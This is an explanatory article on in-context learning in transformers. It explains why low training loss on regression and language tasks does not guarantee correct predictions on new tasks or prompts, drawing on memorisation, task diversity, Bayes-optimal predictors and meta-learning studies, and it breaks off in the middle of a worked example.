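# Fitting the training tasks versus predicting correctly on new queries in in-context learning

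## What is the difference between fitting training tasks and predicting correctly in context?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to infer a task from examples in its input and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with translation. Given the input "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 can continue with "dog". Only the examples show that the task is translation from French to English, so different examples could specify a different task.

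A model learns to predict in context by training on many small prediction problems, but low error on those problems does not guarantee a correct answer to a new prompt. Much of the research on this difference uses regression, the prediction of a number from other numbers, because researchers can calculate the correct answer and compare it with the model's.

Suppose a prompt contains two worked examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the number 4. The two pairs are the context, and the 4 is the query. The task is the hidden rule that links inputs to outputs, here y = w·x with w = 3. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, recovers w from the context. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the estimate for two examples as (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)/(x₁² + x₂²), which gives 15/5 = 3, so the answer is 3 · 4 = 12. A model that learns in context has to do some equivalent of this calculation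 while it processes the prompt.

### A model that ignores its examples

Suppose every training prompt follows the rule y = wx with w = 3, and only the inputs vary. A model that multiplies the query by 3 and never uses the context has zero training error. It also has zero error on inputs that never occurred in training, so an ordinary check on held-out data would not reveal that it ignores the context. Given the context (1, 5), (2, 10), where w = 5, and the query 4, it returns 12 instead of 20. Its squared error on a task with slope w is (w − 3)²x², so for any nonzero query x it is wrong on every task except the training one. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, use this single-task case to motivate their study of task diversity. They expect a model trained on one task to memorise it and answer every prompt as if it came from that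 task.

The problem predates GPT-3. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) described it for meta-learning, which trains a model across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. In one example, a network estimates how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and a few labelled pictures of the object reveal its standard position. When there are few training objects, the network can memorise the standard position of each one, recognise the object in the query picture and ignore the labelled pictures. For an unseen object, only the labelled pictures reveal the standard position, and the network has never learned to use them. In a second example, each patient is a task and the patient's past responses to drugs are the context. A system that memorises the identities of its training patients can prescribe accurately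 for them but disregard a new patient's history.

Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0. This means that for a fixed query x and fixed weights θ, the prediction ŷ carries no information about the context D, so swapping one context for another does not change the prediction. A memorising model can do well on fresh examples of every training task and still fail on a new task. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on fresh examples of the same kind.

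Designers can rule out complete memorisation by choosing tasks that contradict one another, which Yin and colleagues call mutually exclusive tasks. If half the training prompts follow w = 3 and half follow w = 5, over the same inputs, no single function of the query fits both, so the model has to use the context, but only to choose between two slopes. Given the examples (1, 10) and (2, 20) and the query 4, a model that has learned only this choice picks the nearer slope, 5, and returns 20 instead of 40. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) presents the general point as a paradox. For a finite list of training tasks, the optimal predictor for the training objective treats every context as coming from one of those tasks, yet trained models sometimes solve tasks that are not on the list.

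### Two definitions

Garg and colleagues set out the training procedure that much later work follows. For each prompt, they draw a random rule, for example a vector w of 20 weights from a normal distribution, then draw random inputs and use the rule to compute the outputs. The model predicts each output from the pairs before it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared error, averaged over positions in the prompt and over prompts.

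Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, separate the result of this procedure from the ability it is supposed to produce. Write P for a prompt, h for the rule behind it, x for the query and ℓ for a measure of error such as the squared difference. A model f is "trained on in-context examples" if, among all models of its family, it has the smallest value of

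E[ ℓ( f(P), h(x) ) ],

where the average E runs over prompts with N examples, with rules from one stated distribution and inputs from another. A model "in-context learns" a class of rules up to error η if, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a prompt length beyond which the same average is at most η + ε.

The two definitions share a formula but set different requirements. A model is trained on in-context examples if it does at least as well as every other model in its family, so its error can still be large if the whole family performs poorly. In-context learning requires the error itself to stay within a limit. It also concerns prompts of increasing length, whereas the training definition fixes the length at N. The definition of in-context learning makes no reference to training, and Garg and colleagues note that theirs doesn't either. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary least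 squares counts as an in-context learner for linear rules, even though it involves no training.

Both definitions depend on the distribution of rules. If that distribution contains only w = 3, a model that always multiplies by 3 satisfies both, with η = 0. If the slopes instead follow a standard normal distribution and the inputs have unit variance, the same model has an average squared error of 10 at every prompt length. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

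A model can also predict incorrectly without memorising any tasks. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention, a simplified layer of the transformer (the network design behind current language models), because they could calculate its trained behaviour exactly. Their analysis assumes training on an unlimited supply of linear tasks, y = w·x, so there is no fixed list to memorise. For one-dimensional inputs of unit variance, the trained model multiplies the query by the average of x·y over the context and divides by 1 + 2/N, where N is the number of examples in each training prompt. As the test prompt gets longer, the average of x·y approaches w, so the prediction approaches w·x/(1 + 2/N) instead of w·x. If the training prompts had ten examples each, the prediction for a query whose true answer is 12 approaches 10 as examples are added to the test prompt.

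Training produces the division because it lowers the training error. Over ten examples, the average of x·y fluctuates around w, and shrinking a fluctuating estimate reduces its mean squared error. The model still shrinks the estimate in a long test prompt, where the fluctuation has gone. For d-dimensional inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained model in-context learns linear rules up to an error η proportional to 1/N². Although the model is the best in its family on the training objective, only longer training prompts would remove η.

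### Four tests on new prompts

A prompt can be new in several ways, and a model may handle some of them but not others. The table lists four tests, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, for a model whose training prompts used 50 slopes drawn once from a normal distribution centered at zero.

| Test | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen task | Only the particular inputs | One of the 50 slopes, with fresh inputs |
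| New task | The rule | A 51st slope from the same normal distribution |
| Shifted task | The source of the rule | A slope of 30, far outside the usual range |
| Changed prompt | The inputs, the labels or the length | Inputs a hundred times larger, noisy outputs, or 200 examples instead of 40 |

Seen-task error, new-task error and shifted-task error are the average errors on the corresponding tests. The single-task model from the earlier example passes the seen-task test perfectly but fails the new-task test.

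The terminology in published papers can be misleading, especially "in-distribution". Lu and colleagues draw a fixed set of k task vectors before training and use "in-distribution generalization" for new prompts from those same k vectors. They use "ICL task" for new prompts from new vectors. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, also uses in-distribution generalisation to mean handling new sequences correctly when their task vectors occurred in pretraining. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, also refer to in-distribution performance, but they sample a new polynomial for every training sequence. The probability of an exact repeat is therefore zero, so their in-distribution test uses new tasks. Two papers can therefore both report good in-distribution results even though one has shown only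 that its model handles tasks it trained on.

An experiment by Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, shows how much the definition of "in-distribution" matters. Their tasks are "topics", each a set of probabilities for the 64 words of an artificial vocabulary, and the model predicts the next word of a document from the words so far. They count new documents on training topics as in-distribution and documents on a new topic as out-of-distribution, even though the new topic comes from the same source as the training topics. With 32 training topics, a one-layer transformer matched the best possible predictor on the training topics, but on new topics its loss stayed above log 64, the loss of a predictor that gives all 64 words equal probability. Naim and colleagues would call both tests in-distribution.

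Garg and colleagues trained a model on 20-dimensional linear rules, drawing a new rule for every prompt, and found that its accuracy could not be explained by storing the training rules and reusing a similar one. Training had presented 32 million random weight vectors. If the model had answered each test prompt with the best of these, its expected error would have been about 0.2 (squared error divided by the dimension). With 40 examples in the prompt, its actual error was below 0.001.

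Naim and colleagues give two definitions for the harder tests, both with the same tolerance ε. They work with polynomials and without noise, so a sufficient number of examples, p₀, determines the rule exactly. A straight line needs two points, and a polynomial of degree n needs n + 1.

- ICL₁, or in-distribution in-context learning, holds if the prediction lies within ε of the true value for any function from the training distribution, given at least p₀ examples, with all inputs and the query from the training distribution of inputs.
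- ICL₂, or distribution-independent in-context learning, holds if the prediction lies within ε of the true value for every function in the class, every query at which the function is defined, and every context that determines the function uniquely.

For a model trained on straight lines with coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, ICL₁, the in-distribution standard, covers the line 0.5x + 0.2 at x = 0.7. ICL₂, the distribution-independent standard, also covers 40x − 7 at x = 1,000. Least squares satisfies ICL₂ for straight lines because two exact points determine a line wherever they lie. The transformers that Naim and colleagues trained met ICL₁ but failed ICL₂.

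ICL₂ is stricter than any user is likely to need. If a model's estimated slope is wrong by one part in a million, its error will exceed any fixed tolerance once the query is large enough. Knowing that a model fails ICL₂ is therefore not very useful without knowing how far outside the training range the failure begins and how large the error is there. Both definitions are also stricter in form than that of Zhang and colleagues, because they apply to each prompt rather than to an average over prompts.

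Zhang and colleagues divide the possible changes more finely, into three kinds. A task shift is a change in the rules between training and test, and they include noisy outputs in this category. A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. A query shift occurs when the query comes from a different distribution than the inputs in the context, for example when all the examples lie in one region and the query lies in another. The changes in the last row of the table also differ in difficulty. Given long enough prompts, Zhang and colleagues' linear-attention model tolerates noisy outputs, but it fails under covariate shifts.

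### Missing evidence and misused evidence

These tests can judge a prediction against the true answer or against the best answer available from the context. Suppose the rule has two weights, w = (2, 1), and the context holds a single example with input (1, 0) and output 2. For the query (1, 1), the true answer is 3. But the example determines only the first weight and gives no information about the second, so no method can know that the answer is 3. If the second weight is zero on average over the tasks from this source, the best available answer is 2. According to Garg and colleagues, when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the ideal prediction uses only the part of w that lies in the directions covered by the context inputs.

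The best answer depends on the source of tasks. If the second weight were 1 on average, the best answer in the example would be 3. More generally, Zhao points out that for any finite context, many rules may agree on all the examples but disagree on the query, so every prediction depends on both the context and a prior, an assumption about which rules are likely. A trained model gets its prior from its training tasks.

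Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, turn the distinction into an exact equation. Fix a context and a query, and consider all the rules that could lie behind them, each weighted by its probability given the context. For squared error, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the weighted average of the answers these rules give, known as the posterior mean. A predictor that always returns it is the Bayes-optimal predictor for that source of tasks. The expected error of any model then splits into two parts:

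expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayes-optimal one. The posterior variance is the spread of the answers that remain possible given the context, and it is the same for every model.

Suppose the source contains the rules w = 3 and w = 5 in equal numbers, and the only example is the pair (0, 0), which fits both. For the query 4, the possible answers are 12 and 20. The Bayes-optimal prediction is their mean, 16, which neither rule gives. It misses by 4 either way, so its expected squared error is 16. A model that answers 12 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 8 the other half, so its expected squared error is 32. Of that, 16 is posterior variance, the error due to missing evidence. The other 16 is the Bayes gap, the squared distance between the model's answer of 12 and the optimal prediction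 of 16.

More or better training and a more suitable architecture can shrink the Bayes gap, but at test time only further examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance. In the case above, one more pair, such as (1, 5), would resolve the ambiguity. Wakayama and Suzuki measured the Bayes gap directly in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks. The gap generally shrank as they used more or longer training prompts. After enough training, the model's error closely followed that of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture.

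The separation is simpler in experiments without noise. Once a prompt holds enough examples to determine the rule, the posterior variance is zero, and any remaining error comes from the model's failure to use those examples correctly. This is why Naim and colleagues chose noiseless polynomials. The same reasoning applies to the linear rules of Garg and colleagues. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, least squares has no error, while their transformer had an error of 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples. With fewer than 20 examples, even least squares makes errors, so a large error there is not evidence against the model.

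The split alone cannot show whether a model has memorised its training tasks, because the Bayes gap depends on the source of the tasks used to measure it. The model that always multiplies by 3 has a Bayes gap of zero on prompts that all follow w = 3, because it is Bayes-optimal for that source. Its gap is large on prompts with normally distributed slopes. Lu and colleagues therefore use two reference predictors in their setting of noisy linear rules. For prompts from the k training tasks, the best predictor is a weighted average of the k stored task vectors. For prompts with new tasks, it is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and uses no stored tasks.

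The task gap is a model's error on new tasks minus its error on seen tasks. Ridge regression has the same error on both, so its task gap is zero. A large gap is a sign that a model relies on the particular tasks it trained on, but a small gap doesn't show that a model predicts well. A model that answers zero to every query has about the same error on seen and new tasks, yet it is useless on both.

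## Why can a low training loss leave predictions on new prompts undetermined?

The training loss is an average over the training prompts, so two models that agree on those prompts have the same loss however much they differ on others. The earlier model that can only choose between the slopes 3 and 5 has zero loss on noiseless prompts with those slopes, if each prompt includes an example with a nonzero input. Least squares also has zero loss on these prompts, but the two models disagree on a prompt with slope 10. Adding more training prompts with slopes 3 and 5 would not distinguish them, nor would testing on new prompts with those slopes.

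A prompt has no effect on the loss if it never occurs in training, and almost no effect if it occurs very rarely. A low loss can also be uninformative if the model can answer the training prompts without using the examples in them.

### Prompts that never occur in training

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models have this problem by construction. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. The paper compares a model q with the distribution p of its training texts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is q's extra average loss on texts from p relative to a model that reproduces p exactly. If the divergence is zero, q has the lowest possible loss on both the training texts and fresh texts from the same source. However, if a prompt has probability zero under p, the way q continues it does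 not affect the divergence.

One experiment used an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, so it never occurs in training, but adding one more a would still make the counts match. The researchers trained small transformers on this language and then gave them eight-letter prompts that no string in the language begins with. Over 20 training runs, the transformers made the counts match in 43.7% of cases on average, with a range of 34% to 63%.

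Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an extra loss term for these impossible prompts. Models trained on continuations with unequal counts never made the counts match, while models trained on equal counts did so in 83% of cases. Their validation losses were 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively, compared with 0.0215 for ordinary training. Transformers with similar, near-minimal losses can therefore behave very differently on impossible prompts, although the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to 0% or 83%, since both results required the extra loss term. These models store the rule in their weights, whereas in-context learning infers it from examples, but the argument about the loss applies to both.

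Ordinary training can produce models that disagree widely too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every positive training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every negative string had neither property. A model could therefore classify the training strings perfectly either by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. One cluster accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires.

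A third, smaller cluster of models accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis. That rule misclassifies half of the negative training strings, so these models cannot have been using it on the training data. Their behaviour there did not indicate which rule they would follow on new strings.

In regression, a low training loss leaves predictions undetermined when the training prompts miss a whole region of slopes. If training draws slopes from a normal distribution, each individual slope has probability zero, but the loss still constrains the prediction there. A network's output changes gradually with its input, so a large error at slope 2.7 would come with errors at nearby slopes, which do appear in training. With a fixed list of 50 slopes and no noise, a 51st slope usually lies in a missing region. Noise partly fills the gaps, because it occasionally makes a context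 from one of the 50 slopes look like a context from the 51st. The loss then favours the prediction of the discrete Bayes predictor (the best predictor for a finite list of tasks), but only through these rare prompts.

### Prompts that occur rarely

For a language model, the loss above the minimum is a weighted sum. Each prompt contributes its probability multiplied by the divergence between the correct distribution of answers and the model's distribution. Take a group of prompts with a total probability of one in a million, and suppose each has two possible answers. The right answer has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, but the model has them the wrong way round. On each of these prompts, the extra loss is

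0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 · ln 99 ≈ 4.5 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Multiplied by one in a million, this adds about 4.5 millionths of a nat to the average loss. In the experiment with a's and b's, the validation loss of ordinary models had a standard deviation of 0.0011, about 240 times as much. Nobody could detect the error from the loss.

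By the same sum, if a model's loss is within ε of the minimum, its average divergence on a group of prompts with total probability π is at most ε/π, and a low loss alone cannot guarantee a tighter bound. To guarantee an average divergence below 0.1 nats on the one-in-a-million prompts, the loss would have to be within one ten-millionth of a nat of the minimum. A model can still learn such prompts at a higher loss, since a training set of a billion prompts would contain about a thousand of them and each would contribute to the weight updates. But one cannot tell from the average loss whether the model has learned them.

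Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning. They start from a model of text that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which every document has a hidden concept θ drawn at random from a prior distribution. A hidden Markov model then produces the document's tokens by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting a token from each one. The concept θ sets the probabilities of these moves, so the distribution p of all documents is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

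A prompt in this setting consists of n independent examples that share a concept θ*, each followed by a delimiter token, and then a test input. In the examples "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", the shared concept is nationality. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, p itself learns in context, meaning that beyond some number of examples n₀, the most probable next token under p is the correct answer.

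Reizinger and colleagues state in a proposition that a distribution can closely approximate p and still lack this ability. For every ε > 0, there is a number n₁ such that for each n ≥ n₁, some distribution qₙ satisfies KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ε, but its most probable answer after n examples is wrong.

The proof constructs qₙ by copying p everywhere except at the final answer of an n-example prompt. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the best and second-best answers under p. The altered distribution gives the best answer (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and the second-best (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is a small positive number. If a₁ is 0.9 and a₂ is 0.1, both end up near 0.5, with the wrong answer slightly ahead. This change costs at most about log 2 nats per prompt, and it affects only documents that have the exact form of an n-example prompt. The probability of such a document is at most c₂ⁿ, where c₂ is an upper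 limit, below 1, on the chance of a move into a delimiter state. The two factors give

KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) · c₂ⁿ.

With c₂ = 0.5, 20 examples and a very small δ, the right-hand side is less than one millionth of a nat. Because the proof compares distributions rather than samples, unlimited training texts would not change the result.

The proposition establishes that such a distribution exists, but the proof gives no reason to think that training would find it. The distribution is also contrived. It agrees with p after n − 1 examples but gives the wrong answer after n, and the proof may need a different distribution for each n. The result does not cover short prompts, because n has to be large enough to make the prompt format rare.

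The result also depends on assumptions about the text. In this mixture of hidden Markov models, documents with regularly spaced delimiters become exponentially rare as they get longer. Natural text contains many lists, tables and question-and-answer sets, and where prompt-like text is common, wrong answers to it raise the loss. The proof also treats θ* as a single point in a continuous range of concepts, with prior probability zero. With a finite list of concepts, the documents that θ* generates would need a separate bound. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even small transformers with suboptimal loss learn in context. They attribute this to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others.

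### Training prompts that make their context redundant

If the task can be identified from the query alone, a low training loss doesn't determine whether a model uses the context, even on prompts that are common in training. Yin and colleagues studied this memorisation problem, which the single-slope model illustrates. Mutually exclusive tasks prevent it. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) describe one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that does the reverse, so the right label can't be determined from the picture alone.

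Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of model. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses the context into a summary, which a second network combines with the query. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns in context in the sense used here. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) instead updates its weights with a few training steps on the context before making a prediction.

Their simplest experiment used sine curves with 20 different amplitudes. Without further information, both methods learned to infer the amplitude from the context, and they handled new amplitudes well. The researchers then added a code to the input that identified the amplitude of each training curve. This made the context redundant, and both methods stopped using it. The test curves had new amplitudes and random codes. Adding the codes made the CNP worse on these new tasks, with a mean squared error of about 0.9, compared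 with about 0.1 for a version with the remedy described below.

The object-pose task described earlier is more realistic. Yin and colleagues trained on 50 objects and tested on 15 others. On the new objects, the CNP had a mean squared error of 8.48 and MAML had 5.39. Rajendran and colleagues report that the angles are on a scale from 0 to 10. If the angles are spread evenly, always answering 5 gives an error of about 8.3, so the CNP did no better on new objects than a constant guess.

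On this task, training could produce either a model that memorised the objects or one that adapted to the context, depending on the random starting weights and the randomness of the training steps. The memorising models had lower training error, so selecting the model with the lowest training loss would have given one that failed on new objects.

Image classification gave similar results when every class kept the same label throughout training. In a test with 20 classes of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset and one labelled example of each, MAML identified 7.8% of new characters correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Yin and colleagues confirmed the cause by measuring accuracy on the training tasks before MAML adapted to the context. That accuracy was high, which is possible only if the model can classify the training images without using the examples.

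#### A penalty on stored information

To memorise 50 standard positions, a network has to store them in its weights. Yin and colleagues therefore penalise the amount of information in the weights. They replace each weight by a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and they minimise

training loss + β · KL(distribution of the weights ‖ standard normal distribution).

For a single weight, the divergence is (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. A weight with μ = 1 and σ = 0.01 has a precise value, which can carry information about the training tasks, and adds about 4.6 nats. The penalty applies to the weights that could produce an answer from the query alone, but not to those that process the context. The model therefore reaches a low training loss with the smallest penalty by getting the information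 from the context.

The penalty cut the pose error from 8.48 to 2.89 for the CNP and from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout the network, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86. On the Omniglot test, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The gain was smaller on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, where accuracy with five classes and one example of each rose from 26.3% to 43.6%. On the same task, a nearest-neighbour method, which gives the query the label of the most similar example, reached 41.1%.

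The strength β needs tuning. If it is too small, the model still memorises, and if it is too large, the weights cannot store what the task requires. Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information in the network's internal representation of the query, but this sometimes failed. They suspect that the network computed the answer before the point where this limit applied and passed on only the answer, which contains very little information.

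They support the penalty on weights with a bound on the expected error on new tasks. With n training tasks and K query examples in each, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

new-task error ≤ training error + [ √(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1))) ] · √( KL + log(n(K + 1)/δ) ).

The KL term is the penalty. More examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks, because the part of the bound that depends on n remains as K grows. With 50 tasks, that part is about 0.1. For an error measure between 0 and 1, the bound is then informative only if the penalty is below about 100 nats, which is small for a network with thousands of weights.

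#### Changing the labels

Rajendran and colleagues change the training data and leave the model as it is. For each training prompt, they draw a random number ε and add it to every label, both in the context and in the answer to the query. The query no longer determines the answer, because the same picture now has different correct answers in different prompts. Only the context reveals ε. They prove that if the original label can be recovered from the new label and ε, and ε from the input and the new label, the uncertainty about the answer given the query rises by exactly the entropy of ε:

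H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε).

If ε takes one of four values with equal probability, the model has to extract at least two bits from the context. In classification, randomly reordering the class labels has the same effect.

On the pose task, this reduced MAML's error from 3.74 to 2.34, close to the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues reached with their penalty. Rajendran and colleagues obtained the 3.74 by removing weight decay from the original MAML baseline, which had an error of 5.39. About half of the penalty's apparent improvement could therefore come from correcting a badly tuned baseline.

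Their experiment on MiniImagenet separates two effects of shuffling. With fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy on new classes. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and forming new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. So most of the gain came from making the context necessary, and the rest from the greater variety of tasks.

A model that is forced to use the context may still not learn everything the context could reveal. Suppose all training prompts follow y = 3x + ε, where ε is constant within a prompt but changes between prompts. A model can fit them by assuming a slope of 3 and estimating only ε. Given the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10), which follow y = 5x, it estimates ε as 3, the average of the offsets 2 and 4. For the query x = 4, it then predicts 15 instead of 20. Rajendran and colleagues likewise warn that their method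 may not remove every mismatch between training tasks and test tasks.

Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, observed that when a model memorises, the summaries it computes from different contexts become nearly identical. They added a loss term that rewards distance between the summaries and report an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. A model needs distinct summaries to adapt, but they are not sufficient, because the rest of the network could still ignore them.

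Redundant context does not always lead to memorisation. In an easier Omniglot test with five classes, Rajendran and colleagues kept the labels fixed, so MAML could have memorised each character's label. With early stopping, it still reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters, against 98.7% with full shuffling.

### Selection among models of equal loss

That result supports the main reply to the arguments above, which is that a given architecture and training method reach only some of the many solutions a loss function may allow, and reach some more often than others. If the solutions they usually reach work on new prompts, it matters little that bad solutions with the same loss exist.

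Architecture can have a large effect on predictions for new prompts, even when test loss is almost the same. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several types of network on strings that begin with b and contain an even number of a's, then tested them on prompts that break the first rule by beginning with a. Test loss was 0.276 for an LSTM (an older recurrent network), 0.274 for Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and 0.277 for a transformer. The LSTM completed the rule-breaking prompts with an even number of a's in 86% of cases, Mamba in 59% and the transformer in 45%, where chance is 50%. The transformer's results varied so much between runs that some runs must have been nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. The transformer did best on more complex languages, so no architecture had the most useful bias for every language.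 The comparison is imperfect because the researchers took the lowest loss and the highest accuracy from each run, which may come from different points in training.

When training leaves open how a model should continue a prompt, Mészáros and colleagues also propose weighting every explanation of the training data by its simplicity and continuing the prompt according to the simplest ones. This gives impossible prompts a definite answer, but the answer comes from the preference for simplicity, not from the loss. The ideal version of this method is impossible to compute.

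Which rule is simpler depends on the network, as Li and colleagues' parenthesis classifiers show. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers learned either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay, which researchers often describe as a push towards simpler solutions, made the counting rule more common in models with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in models with two.

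The training data also influence which solution the optimiser reaches, even when a better one exists. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on sequences that combined 100 artificial facts with 10 templates, which stand in for different ways to phrase a fact. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates. All models eventually performed perfectly on the training combinations. But when each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, models often failed on new combinations, and for some kinds of template further training did not help.

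Behnia and colleagues then transplanted the input and output layers, which convert tokens to vectors and back, from a model trained on more varied data. With these layers in place, the rest of the network learned a solution that worked on new combinations, using the same limited data as before. The network could therefore have used weights that generalised, but ordinary training had not reached them. Because the experiment concerns facts stored in the weights, it is only indirect evidence about which solution training selects for in-context learning.

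Two 2026 papers find that loss is also an unreliable guide to ability in language models. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same data using either AdamW, a standard optimiser, or Nexus, which modifies AdamW's updates to favour weights at which the gradients from different batches of data point in similar directions. The loss on held-out pretraining data was 1.606 with AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 44% with AdamW and 59% with Nexus. The mathematics result is the extreme case, since the average over eight benchmarks rose only from 37.1% to 40.3% and one score fell by about three points. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares models with small differences in architecture and finds that pretraining loss does not predict how well they handle long inputs.

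Chen and colleagues offer a simple model of how equal losses can hide such differences. Suppose the loss on each task is a quadratic bowl with curvature a, and let σ² measure how far apart the lowest points of the bowls lie. For a model trained on K tasks, the expected loss on a new task from the same source is

training loss + (a/K) · σ².

Two solutions with the same training loss can therefore perform differently on new tasks, and the one whose tasks have nearby minima does better. The difference shrinks as K grows. The formula illustrates the effect but does not predict its size, because real loss surfaces are not quadratic and mathematics benchmarks are not random draws from the pretraining sources.

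In in-context learning, whether a model ends up with a general solution or a memorising one can depend on when training stops. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* describes the general solution as an underfitted version of the memorising one, with training reaching the general solution first and later losing it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that more diverse data slow memorisation but hardly affect how long the general solution takes to form.

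The reply explains why trained models often do better on new prompts than their loss guarantees, but the loss is still not a reliable test. Which solution training selects varies with depth, optimiser and data, and sometimes with the random seed alone. Li and colleagues looked for evidence in attention patterns, which show how strongly the network draws on each part of the input. Using only strings of the training kind, they identified models in which some attention patterns tracked violations of the nesting rule. These models usually went on to apply the rule to the unfamiliar strings. The link was a correlation across many similar models. When the researchers disabled the components responsible for these patterns, they found that some had been pushing the model away from the nesting rule.

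## What does the best predictor for a finite set of training tasks do with a new task?

Linear regression has exact formulas for both the best predictor for a fixed list of training tasks and the best predictor for new tasks from the same source. Researchers can therefore check which of the two a trained model resembles.

### Two task distributions, two optimal predictors

Suppose M task vectors, w₁ to w_M, come from a standard normal distribution and then stay fixed. Each training prompt uses one of them, chosen at random, and its outputs follow y = w·x plus noise with variance σ². For squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean. Since the answer to a query x is w·x, one can average the task vectors first and then multiply by the query. The prediction is ŵ·x, with

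ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw,

L(w) = exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / (2σ²) ).

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood L(w) measures how well a task w fits the context examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, derived two predictors from this expression by using different priors.

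Under the training distribution, each task on the list has probability 1/M and every other task has probability zero. The integrals become sums, and the factor 1/M cancels:

ŵ_discrete = Σₘ L(wₘ) wₘ / Σₘ L(wₘ).

The best predictor for a finite set of training tasks is the discrete Bayes predictor. The weight it gives each task falls steeply as the task's squared error on the context grows. With a noise variance of 0.25, a task whose total squared error is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of the other's weight. After enough examples, one task usually has nearly all the weight.

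For new tasks from the same source, the prior is the normal distribution itself. Then p(w)·L(w) is proportional to

exp( −[ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + σ²|w|² ] / (2σ²) ).

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the w that minimises the expression in square brackets. Ridge regression minimises the same expression, and setting its derivative to zero gives

ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

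where the rows of X are the context inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The strength of the penalty on large weights is σ² because the task weights have variance 1, and for weights with variance τ² it would be σ²/τ².

With no examples in the context, the discrete predictor uses the average of the training tasks, and ridge uses zero. For a fixed context, the two predictions converge as the number of training tasks M grows, because a large random sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from.

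### An example with two training tasks

Suppose the training tasks are only w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt is then drawn from a new task, w = 3. All its context inputs are 1 and its labels happen to contain no noise, so every example is (1, 3). The query is 2, so the true answer is 6.

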